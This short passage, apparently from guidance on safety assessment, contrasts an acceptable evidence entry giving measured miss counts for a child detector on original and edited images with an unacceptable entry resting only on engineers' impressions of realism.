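| Acceptable | With headlights, the detector missed 12 of 150 real children on the closed road. After the team cut out the same children and pasted them back, it missed 27. The team improved the cut-outs, remade all 300 images with headlights and repeated the check. The detector then missed the same 12 as in the original frames. The check covers five children on one road. |
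| Unacceptable | Three engineers inspected the images and found them realistic. Any effect of the editing is negligible. |

The assessor can check every number in the first entry against the logged images. The engineers may be right that the effect in the second entry is negligible, but they give no measurement of it, so the assessor has nothing to check.
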